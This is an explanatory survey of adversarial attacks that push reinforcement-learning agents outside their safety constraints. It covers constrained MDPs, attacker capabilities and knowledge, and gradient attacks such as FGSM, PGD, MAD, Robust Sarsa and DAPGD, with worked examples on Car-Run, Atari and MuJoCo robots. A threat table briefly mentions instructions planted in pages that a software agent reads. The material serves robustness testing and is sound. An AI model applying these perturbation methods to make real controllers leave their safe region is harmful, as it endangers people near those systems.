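# Adversarial attacks that push learned agents out of their safe region

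## Learned agents, safe regions and what an attacker may change

An adversarial attack on a learned agent is a deliberate search for an input or situation in which the agent breaks a limit that its designers claim it respects. The agent may be a controller for a simulated car, a walking robot, a game player, a robot arm that follows spoken instructions, or a software assistant that reads and clicks on web pages. Designers normally check such a limit by running the agent many times under ordinary conditions and counting the violations. An attack replaces those conditions with chosen ones, which can cause many more violations. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) took controllers that broke almost no constraints in undisturbed simulation and made them unsafe with small, calculated changes to their sensor readings.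 An attack need not be malicious, since a model's developer can use the same methods to find its weaknesses, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

Whether an attack has refuted anything depends on what the designers claimed. The terms used to state such claims come mostly from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. They also apply to agents that learned in other ways, such as by imitating people.

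### The agent, its reward and its safety cost

An agent is a trained system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and so affects what it observes next. Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) is a free collection of simulated robot tasks for training and assessing agents under safety constraints. In one task, Car-Run, a small car drives along a corridor towards a distant target and must stay between the corridor's sides and below a speed limit. The state is the full condition of the simulated world at one moment, including the car's position, direction and speed. The agent receives an observation of the state, which may not match the state exactly because sensors can be imprecise, as Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps the observation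 to an action or to probabilities over actions.

After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. In Car-Run, the reward is mainly how much closer the car got to the target during that step. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

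A value function gives the average return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. The Q-function gives the average return if the agent first takes a specified action and then follows its policy. Computing either exactly is infeasible for all but small tasks, so training usually fits a network, called the critic, to approximate them. There can be one critic for reward and another for safety. The safety critic is useful to an attacker because it estimates the safety violations likely to follow any action in any state.

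The usual mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone and not on the route by which the agent got there. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost $c$, a number charged for each step on which a constraint is broken, and a cost limit $d$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

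$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the safety cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the trajectories that chance and the policy can produce.

Designers could instead subtract the cost from the reward and train on a single number. Liu and colleagues argue against this because someone must then set by hand how much progress offsets a violation, and the resulting score is hard to interpret. Keeping the two separate also has a more practical benefit for testers, who could miss an attack if they watched only the reward. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated driving agent whose safety cost climbed while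 its reward stayed almost level.

The discount factor changes what a cost limit means. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value Liu and colleagues used, a violation on the last step of a 300-step episode counts a little over a fifth as much as one on the first. An agent that violates the constraint on all 300 steps has a discounted cost of about 155 and an undiscounted cost of 300. Fan and colleagues define the training constraint with the discounted sum but measure attacks with the undiscounted one. This is sensible, since a late collision is as bad as an early one, but a limit set for one sum does not transfer to the other.

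### Stating the safe region

The safe region is the set of states, actions or behaviours that the agent is claimed to stay within. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven numerical ways of writing a safety constraint and mentions others written in formal logic or ordinary language. A tester can treat each of these constraints as a set of states, a limit on expected total cost, or a rule about conduct.

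The safe region is easiest to understand as a set of states. Designers mark some states as unsafe and claim that the agent never enters them. In Car-Run, the unsafe states are those in which the car is more than 2 units to the side of the centre line. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the strict version, a hard constraint at every step. If outcomes are partly random, designers may instead claim that the probability of an episode containing an unsafe state is small, for example at most 1 in 100. Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint.

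Such a set doesn't show how far or for how long an agent has left it. A car one millimetre outside the corridor and a car that has left it at full speed both count as outside, as do a one-step slip and a 200-step excursion. A state inside the set can also make leaving it unavoidable, as when a car just short of the boundary is heading outwards too fast for any steering to save it. It may also be impossible to write the set down as a formula. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which have a formula that a program can check, from implicit ones, for which developers have to train a function to recognise violations. "Lateral position within 2" is explicit, but "no harm to bystanders" needs a trained network, which may have adversarial inputs of its own.

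The constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to the safety cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward, so that existing training algorithms need little change. However, it permits individual violations, including quite serious ones. Suppose the limit is 5, an episode has 300 steps and each violating step adds 1 to the cost. An agent that leaves the corridor for five steps in every episode meets the limit. So does an agent that stays inside the corridor for 59 episodes out of 60 and spends the whole of the sixtieth outside. Liu and colleagues note in a remark on one of their proofs that the constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a single trajectory need not satisfy it.

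The two forms are connected by an inequality. If each violating step costs 1 and nothing is discounted, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation in the episode}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}].$$

An expected cost of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. For an expected cost of 5, the same bound is 500%, which rules nothing out. *FISAR* (2020) describes how to turn a rule about individual steps into a rule about total cost, by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and summing without discounting over a finite number of steps. The two rules are equivalent when the limit on total cost is zero. An intermediate rule requires every episode, not just the average, to keep its total within the limit. With a limit of 5, that would rule out the disastrous sixtieth episode but still allow five bad steps in an episode.

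Rules about conduct cover constraints that are hard to express as a set or a sum. They may concern order and timing ("after touching the boundary, the car slows down within ten steps") or permitted actions ("the assistant makes no payment before the user has confirmed it"). Researchers write some of these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A shield is a separate program that can enforce such a rule by checking each proposed action and replacing any that would break it. Wachi and colleagues also cite work that states constraints in plain language, which suits agents that follow text.

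The main weakness of a conduct rule is that its terms can be hard to apply. A program can check a condition such as "before the user has confirmed it" only if the system reliably records confirmations, and two honest judges can disagree about whether an agent broke a rule written in plain language. A list of permitted actions has a further gap, since a sequence of permitted actions can still lead to a bad outcome.

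An attack that succeeds against one form of safety requirement can fail against another. A single step outside the corridor breaks a requirement that the agent never leave it, but barely changes an average with a limit of 5.

### From altered images to altered observations

Adversarial examples first became known through image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. Schott and colleagues write the search for one as a small optimisation problem: given an original input $x$ and a classifier $f$, find the closest $x'$ for which the output changes,

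$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

More often, testers fix in advance the largest change the attacker may make, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and ask how much damage is possible within it. How they measure the change matters a good deal. The most common choice limits each coordinate separately, written $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so every pixel in an image may shift by up to $\epsilon$ at once. Another choice limits the overall length of the change, so a large shift in one pixel leaves less for the rest. Attackers have more scope when inputs have many coordinates, because many tiny shifts can add up to a large effect on the output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the sensitivity as most pronounced in high-dimensional inputs. Attackers can find suitable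 shifts quickly with gradient methods.

Judging the outcome of an attack on an image classifier is simple and requires only one input and one output. The picture has a correct label, and the change is too small to alter that label, so any other output is a mistake.

An attack on an agent has to be judged by whether the agent leaves the safe region, because a changed action is not evidence of a safety failure. At most moments several actions are acceptable, so there is no single correct label to compare with. An altered observation that turns the wheel by a few degrees may do no harm, and may even help. Liu and colleagues found that an attack designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible often lowered its reward without raising its safety cost, probably because an agent that performs badly stays away from the risky parts of the task.

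Each action also changes the next input. In an observation attack, the agent receives $o_t + \delta_t$ in place of the true observation $o_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change, and the step runs as follows:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

An altered observation can affect the next state $s_{t+1}$ only through the action $a_t$, because $s_{t+1}$ depends on that action and the true state $s_t$, which the attacker has not changed. Schott and colleagues conclude that an altered observation affects the rest of the trajectory only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. If the attacker instead changes the physics of the environment, the same action leads directly to a different state.

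Errors also accumulate. If false readings make the car drift sideways by 0.01 at every step, a car that starts on the centre line reaches a boundary at 2 after 200 steps. But if the attack stops after 20 steps, a competent policy will read the car's true position and steer back. The timing and duration of an attack can therefore matter as much as the size of each change.

Unlike classification, an episode can also end early, which can make a stronger attack look weaker. When Fan and colleagues raised the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 in a task where a simulated drone flies in a circle, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets because the drone did not stay in the air long enough to accumulate as much.

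### What the attacker may change and know

Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Here the goal is to make the agent leave its safe region, so attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the agent and what the attacker can alter. Attacks on a trained agent change its inputs or its situation but not its weights, whereas poisoning tampers with the data, rewards or code from which the agent learns.

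| | Power | What it covers | Example | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Observations | The readings on their way from sensor to policy | A small error added to a speed reading | The true state of the world |
| Change | Actions | The commands on their way from policy to motors | A steering command shifted by two degrees | The policy's input |
| Change | Surroundings | Objects, lighting, friction and other conditions | A printed sticker in the camera's view | The sensor signal itself |
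| Change | Other agents | The behaviour of another player, vehicle or program | A car ahead that brakes at odd moments | The target's sensors and motors, except by ordinary interaction |
| Change | Instructions | Text or speech that the agent takes as guidance | A sentence planted in a page that a software agent reads | The agent's weights and code |
| Know | Weights | The policy's parameters, hence its gradients and any number of trial runs | A developer testing its own product | Possibly the critics |
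| Know | Outputs only | The action that the agent returns for each input sent to it | A customer with access to a service | Weights and gradients |
| Know | Recordings only | Logs of past observations and actions | A published set of demonstration runs | Any reply to a new input |

Each test assumes that the attacker can change at least one thing and has a certain level of knowledge. Some of these combinations are much more realistic than others. An attacker can put a sticker on a wall without any access to the robot, but adding numbers to a sensor signal requires a way into the machine or its data link. Lists of targets also depend on the kind of agent their compilers had in mind. Wu and colleagues list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies, but omit instructions, which are the most exposed input of any agent that takes orders in text.

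The knowledge rows group together kinds of access that an attacker may have separately in practice. Fan and colleagues divide them into the target's gradients, its critics, the right to query it, a written safety specification, demonstrations, and access to the task environment. An attacker who has the weights may not have the critics, because an agent needs its critics during training but can run without them. The label "recordings only" also leaves out some of what the attacker needs. In the main experiments of Fan and colleagues, the attacker's only information about each target was 20 recorded episodes, but the attacker also needed a matching task environment to practise in, the task's rewards, and the ability to read and alter the live observations once the attack began.

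A white-box attacker has access to the weights and gradients, but usage of "black-box" varies. Demontis and colleagues reserve it for an attacker who knows nothing and call partial knowledge "gray-box", whereas Fan and colleagues call controllers black-box even though their attacker has recordings. The looser sense, in which black-box means without access to the weights and gradients, is more convenient.

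Testers often give the attacker more knowledge than any real opponent would have. Demontis and colleagues concede that this white-box setting is often unrealistic but defend it as a worst-case evaluation. That defence holds only if the search finds the worst input, which it can miss. When a weak white-box attack achieves little, a stronger one might still achieve more.

### A complete claim for Car-Run

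With these parts in hand, a safety claim for the simulated car can look like this:

> *In Car-Run episodes of 300 steps, begun from the simulator's usual distribution of starting states, this fixed controller has an expected total safety cost of at most 5, without discounting. A step costs 1 if, after it, the car's lateral position lies more than 2 from the centre line, or its speed exceeds 1.5, or both; otherwise it costs 0. The limit holds even if an attacker who knows the weights of the policy and of its critics alters the observation before every decision, by at most 0.05 on each coordinate, in raw units.*

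The cost rule and the 300 steps follow Fan and colleagues, who state the position and speed thresholds in the simulator's own units. The limit of 5 and the budget of 0.05 are the values Liu and colleagues used to train their Car-Run agents. Fan and colleagues tested controllers that Liu and colleagues had released, but the two papers use different episode lengths and cost rules, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues trained on runs of 200 steps and added the two violations together, so a car that is both out of the corridor and over the speed limit incurs a cost of 2 per step. Fan and colleagues cap the cost at 1 per step. A limit of 5 allows violations on 2.5% of steps in the shorter episode (if the two violations never coincide) and on 1.7% in the longer.

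Most phrases in the claim rule out a way to explain away a disappointing result. "This fixed controller" means everything that runs, including any filter that corrects the network's output; Fan and colleagues define their target in the same way. "Expected" means that single episodes may exceed 5. Designers who do not want to allow that can instead write "in at least 99% of episodes the car commits no violation", a different claim that requires a different count. "Before every decision" means that the attacker can act at all 300 steps. If episodes can end early, the claim needs to specify how to count the missing steps. On a physical robot, Fan and colleagues counted every step not driven after the car left the track as a violation.

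"In raw units" looks like a technicality and is not one. Many controllers normalise their observations before the network receives them: they subtract each coordinate's average in training and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that all coordinates have a similar spread. A budget can apply before that operation or after it. A change of 0.05 in raw units becomes $0.05/\sigma$ after normalisation, and a change of 0.05 in normalised units corresponds to $0.05\,\sigma$ in the raw reading. With invented but plausible standard deviations for three coordinates, the two budgets compare like this:

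| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Raw budget of 0.05, in normalised units | Normalised budget of 0.05, in raw units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral position | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Distance to target | 20 | 0.0025 | 1.0 |

For the second kind of budget, the claim would have to end with "by at most 0.05 of that coordinate's standard deviation, as stored with the controller". In the example, this attacker can falsify the speed by a fifth as much as under the first budget, and the distance by twenty times as much. A controller could pass either test and fail the other, so readers of a report that gives only "$\epsilon = 0.05$" can't know which one it passed. Normalised budgets also make it harder to compare two controllers, because the standard deviations come from each controller's own training and the same figure may permit different physical disturbances.

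Raw budgets keep their physical meaning but are not directly comparable across tasks. Fan and colleagues apply theirs before any normalisation, so they use different ranges for different tasks, such as 0.05 to 0.20 for Car-Run and 0.003 to 0.007 for the driving simulator MetaDrive. A raw budget also doesn't automatically correspond to any real sensor. Liu and colleagues gave the cars a budget of 0.05 and the drones and four-legged robots 0.025, explaining that the car tasks are simpler and easier to train. That is a reasonable basis for comparing training methods, but a claim that a real vehicle is safe needs a budget based on the error of its actual sensors, or on what an intruder could plausibly write into the signal.

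In some systems, the limit on an attacker's changes cannot be stated in physical units. The policy that drove Fan and colleagues' robot round an indoor track does not receive camera pixels. A separate network first compresses each image into 128 numbers, and the system adds the measured speed and turning rate. The attacker could alter each of these 130 values by up to 0.1. For the 128 image values, this limit does not correspond to a distance or a brightness. So the results can support a claim only about an intruder inside the perception software, which is how Fan and colleagues describe their threat. They did not try to fool the camera itself.

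## Computing a perturbation that changes one decision

In the claim about the simulated car, an attacker can shift every coordinate of an observation by up to 0.05 before each decision. A tester has to choose those shifts but cannot try them all, because even if each shift is either fully up or fully down, an observation with 30 coordinates has more than a billion combinations. A white-box attacker can avoid nearly all of that search by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change in each input affects the agent's output.

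### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers. The attacker first picks a loss $J$, a number that rises as the model's output moves the way the attacker wants. The gradient $g = \nabla_x J(x)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each input coordinate increases. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

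$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each coordinate has its own term in the sum and can move by at most $\epsilon$, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the attacker raises the input by the full $\epsilon$, and where it is negative the attacker lowers it by $\epsilon$:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{estimated gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

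A policy with two inputs and two actions is small enough to attack by hand. It computes the score $w\cdot s$ with $w = (2, -3)$, and steers left if the score is positive and right if it is negative. In the true state $s = (0.10, 0.05)$, the score is $0.20 - 0.15 = 0.05$, so the agent steers left. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon = 0.02$ lowers the score by decreasing the first input and increasing the second. The agent then observes $(0.08, 0.07)$, computes a score of $0.16 - 0.21 = -0.05$, and steers right. The perturbation lowers the score by $0.02 \times (2+3) = 0.10$, twice the amount needed to bring it to zero.

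Random noise of the same size usually fails to change the action. If both errors are uniform between $-0.02$ and $0.02$, the action flips only when $2\delta_1 - 3\delta_2 < -0.05$. That region is a triangle in one corner of the square of allowed changes and covers about 13% of the square, so a tester who tried one noisy reading would miss the failure roughly seven times out of eight.

The gap between the sign step and random noise grows with the number of inputs. If there are $n$ weights, all of magnitude $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$ because every coordinate pushes it the same way. Under uniform noise, some coordinates push the score up and others push it down, so the total change has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$. The sign step is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ times as large as a typical noisy change. In the two-input example, the score was 1.2 standard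 deviations of the noise away from zero. With 100 equally weighted inputs and a score that a sign step of size $\epsilon/2$ could again overturn, the distance is 8.7 standard deviations, and noise would practically never flip the action.

For a linear score, the sign step is the worst change the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that deep networks are fragile because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise and found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The method often works, but the linear explanation is doubtful, and a single straight step can miss the worst input.

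### Several smaller steps

FGSM always uses the whole budget, so it can overshoot the maximum when the loss curves. For example, if the loss depends on one coordinate as $J(\delta) = \delta - 50\delta^2$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to $0.02$, where the loss is back to zero and the attacker has gained nothing. Two steps of $0.005$ would have reached the peak at $0.01$.

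Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as FGSM repeated with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the permitted region. When the budget limits each coordinate separately, it clips each one to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the search path can curve. Many versions begin at a random point in the box instead of at $x$, as *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes, and the attacker can repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. From a random start, a coordinate may have to cross the whole box, so the number of steps times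 $\alpha$ should be at least $2\epsilon$. PGD still finds only a local maximum. On the two-input policy it gives the same answer as FGSM, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere.

### Replacing the label with an action

Unlike an image, an observation has no correct label for the attacker's loss to use, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, put the agent's own preferred action in its place. If $a^*$ is the most probable action for the clean observation, the loss is

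$$J(\delta) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s+\delta),$$

which rises as the preferred action becomes less likely. This assumes that the agent acts well when nobody interferes. If $a^*$ was already a poor choice, the attack may improve matters.

Attacking an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action requires one more step. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action and picks the action with the largest. Almost any tiny change of input leaves its choice the same, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. The attack on the two-input policy above used the score itself for the same reason, since the sign of the score is constant on either side of zero. Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, and differentiated the probabilities. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still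 picked the action with the largest Q-value.

Making one action less likely doesn't determine which action replaces it, unless there are only two. Pong has six actions, and Kos and Song (2017) point out in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that several of them have exactly the same effect. An attack could switch the agent's choice between two of these without changing how the paddle moves. An attacker can instead choose a target action $a^\dagger$ and use gradient descent to reduce the loss $-\log \pi(a^\dagger \mid s+\delta)$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the agent's value function to identify the worst action and makes that action as likely as possible. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the attacker can minimise the squared distance between the agent's action and the target, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026)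 describe in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*.

### The first attacks on game players

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two methods that produce probabilities over actions, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three that performed well. Each policy received the last four frames as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. They applied FGSM to this input and averaged the score over ten runs.

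In many cases a budget of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. The estimate for linear policies makes this less surprising, since four such frames contain 28,224 values, which makes $\sqrt{3n}$ about 290. A change of 0.001 is only a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues mention this to show that the change is invisible, but storing the altered frame as an 8-bit image would also erase most of it. The result therefore applies to an attacker who can change the policy's input after the conversion to 8 bits.

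The experiments also included a budget on the total change, equal to $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attacker can turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. These attacks lowered scores the most for a given $\epsilon$, and in Pong one of them drew a fake ball below the real one. DQN agents seemed more fragile than the others, but this is weak evidence about the training methods, because some combinations of game and method had only one policy and a single FGSM step may not find the worst input for any of them. Perturbations computed on one agent often worked on another, so an attacker may not need the target's weights.

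Kos and Song independently compared gradient attacks with noise on an agent trained with A3C to play Pong from a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels. Uniform noise between 0 and 0.02 did little harm, while noise up to 0.05 badly damaged its play. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, with tested budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, a fiftieth and a tenth of the harmful noise level. For a linear policy with equal weights and an input of that size, the ratio of harmful noise to FGSM budget would be about 73. The comparison is rough because their noise only brightened pixels, so it raised the brightness of the whole image as well as scrambling it.

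Their second experiment tested how often the attacker has to act, with $\epsilon$ at 0.001 throughout. Altering only every tenth frame did not work well. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine in between, the attack was as effective as computing one for each frame. One perturbation can evidently fool the agent on several similar frames, which saves the attacker most of the computation. In a third version, they attacked only when the agent's own value estimate was above a threshold, a sign that it was about to score. This took about 120 perturbations per episode, against 125 for the every-tenth-frame attack, and did far more damage. When the attacker plans over a whole episode, choosing when to attack is a separate problem.

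Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent chose as they moved a single frame along the FGSM direction and along a random one. The map was fragmented, with small patches of different actions close together, whereas the two-input policy would produce a map with one straight border. It remained fragmented after they retrained the agent on noise or on FGSM perturbations. The retrained agents resisted FGSM better, even at budgets they had not trained on, but Kos and Song warned that slower attacks might still work.

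### Continuous actions and the zero gradient

A robot's controller rarely chooses from a list. It usually outputs the centre $\mu(s)$ and spread $\Sigma$ of a bell curve over motor commands and samples a command from it, so no single preferred action can serve as the label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, instead move the whole distribution as far as possible. Their maximal action difference attack, or MAD, maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\Sigma$ does not depend on the observation, this is

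$$D(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)\big).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to commands the agent normally varies little. The attack needs no critic, and the same formula applies to a deterministic controller with $\Sigma$ set to the identity matrix.

FGSM cannot start this search from the clean input. The divergence is never negative and is zero at $\delta = 0$, where the clean and perturbed distributions are the same, so this point is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The sign of the gradient is also zero, so each FGSM step leaves the input unchanged. A random start solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient steps.

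The random starting point also affects where the search ends. Suppose the score in the earlier example is the mean of a steering command, $\mu(s) = w\cdot s = 0.05$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $D = (w\cdot\delta)^2 / 0.02$, and its gradient is $100\,(w\cdot\delta)\,w$. The search ends at $\delta = (0.02, -0.02)$, where the command is $0.15$, if the start raises the score, and at $(-0.02, 0.02)$, where the command is $-0.05$, if the start lowers it. Both perturbations have a divergence of 0.5, so they are equally good under MAD's objective, but only one is dangerous for a car beside the left-hand boundary. A tester can keep the results from several starts and check which ones lead out of the safe region.

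Zhang and colleagues justify the objective with a theorem. Let $T$ be the largest total variation distance that any permitted change produces in any state, where total variation is the biggest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. The value that the agent can lose to the best possible attacker is then at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,R_{\max}\,T,$$

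where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute size, for one step. This gives a guarantee when $T$ is tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}T$, while two discounted returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem rules nothing out unless $T$ is below about 1%. It also works in one direction only. A large change in the action distribution does not have to break a safety constraint, as Liu and colleagues' results showed.

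### Searches that fail on fragile agents

A gradient attack can return a harmless perturbation because no harmful one exists or because the search failed. Multiplying the two-input policy's weights by 10,000 gives $w = (20{,}000, -30{,}000)$ and a score of 500. The policy still makes the same choice in every state, and the same change of 0.02 still flips its decision. But if the attacker first turns the score into a probability, the probability of steering left is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so the attack fails to find the harmful perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) mentions this kind of saturation as one way a defence of an image classifier can appear to work. Using the raw score as the loss avoids this problem.

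*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes other causes. A step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding a sensor reading, leaves the attacker with a missing or wrong gradient. Randomness inside the agent makes any single gradient unreliable, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. Training may unintentionally have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that the gradient changed direction much more during a PGD attack in models trained with reinforcement learning. This makes harmful inputs harder to find, but they may be just as common in these models.

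Attacks that rely on a critic have a further weak point. The attacker looks for an observation that makes the agent take an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and the gradient is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta\, Q\big(s, \mu(s+\delta)\big) = \Big(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

If the critic is flat, meaning that its estimate hardly varies with the action, the second part is close to zero however sensitive the policy is. The sign step then turns tiny, possibly meaningless gradient values into full-sized changes, so the attack amounts to random noise that takes more computation to produce. The same can happen with a critic trained on safety cost.

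Zhang and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by attacking simulated walking robots trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. PPO trains a critic that values states but not actions, so the usual critic attack looked for the observation with the lowest estimated value. This is a poor goal because it measures how bad it would be to be in the false state, not how bad it would be to act on the false observation in the true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a new Q-function for each finished agent, with a penalty on sharp changes in value between similar actions. They called the resulting attack Robust Sarsa. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with budgets in normalised units.

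| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Usual critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

A tester who tried only the first three attacks on Walker2d would have called the agent robust, since none of them reduced its reward by more than 4%. Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80%. The attack using the usual critic did less harm than random noise, which was already a warning sign. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a related check, that an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. MAD passed this check on Walker2d, where it did slightly better than noise, but still missed the failure. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist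 Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to a widely used set of five such checks. A failed check is good reason to distrust a result, but passing all of them doesn't prove that the search was sound.

### What later gradient attacks improved

FGSM and PGD are still standard. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing how robust reinforcement learning agents are, includes both, along with an attack that by default alters only the two most influential coordinates at each step. Most newer methods keep the sign step and change the loss or the way the attacker follows the gradient. Some add momentum, for example, so that one unusual gradient does not misdirect the search.

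Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, identified a fault in how PGD had been applied to robots. The usual version samples one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, then searches for a perturbation that increases the difference between them. Near the start of the search, that difference is mostly sampling noise, so the gradient is mostly noise too. Their attack, DAPGD, instead compares the two policies' full action distributions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little they overlap. They tested it on simulated racing cars with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 1,000 episodes per attack in each of three separate experiments. DAPGD did the most damage in all three tasks. Ordinary PGD with 50 steps did less damage than a single step of FGSM in every task,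 as one would expect from a search that follows noise.

Duan and colleagues report that, in agents without special training, DAPGD reduced reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best older method. The advantage varied widely by task. In their table of rewards, it is about 6% and 5% in two tasks and 45% in the third. They did not compare DAPGD with MAD, which had used whole distributions since 2020. When the policy's spread does not depend on the observation, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the divergence that MAD maximises. A constant factor does not change a sign step, so the two attacks would take identical steps from the same starting point.

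After each step, their printed algorithm adds the clipped change to the current point, whereas PGD adds it to the original input. Over 50 steps this would move the observation far outside the allowed box, so it is probably a misprint. A tester who copied it would overstate the attack's damage, but could catch the error by checking the final perturbation against the budget.

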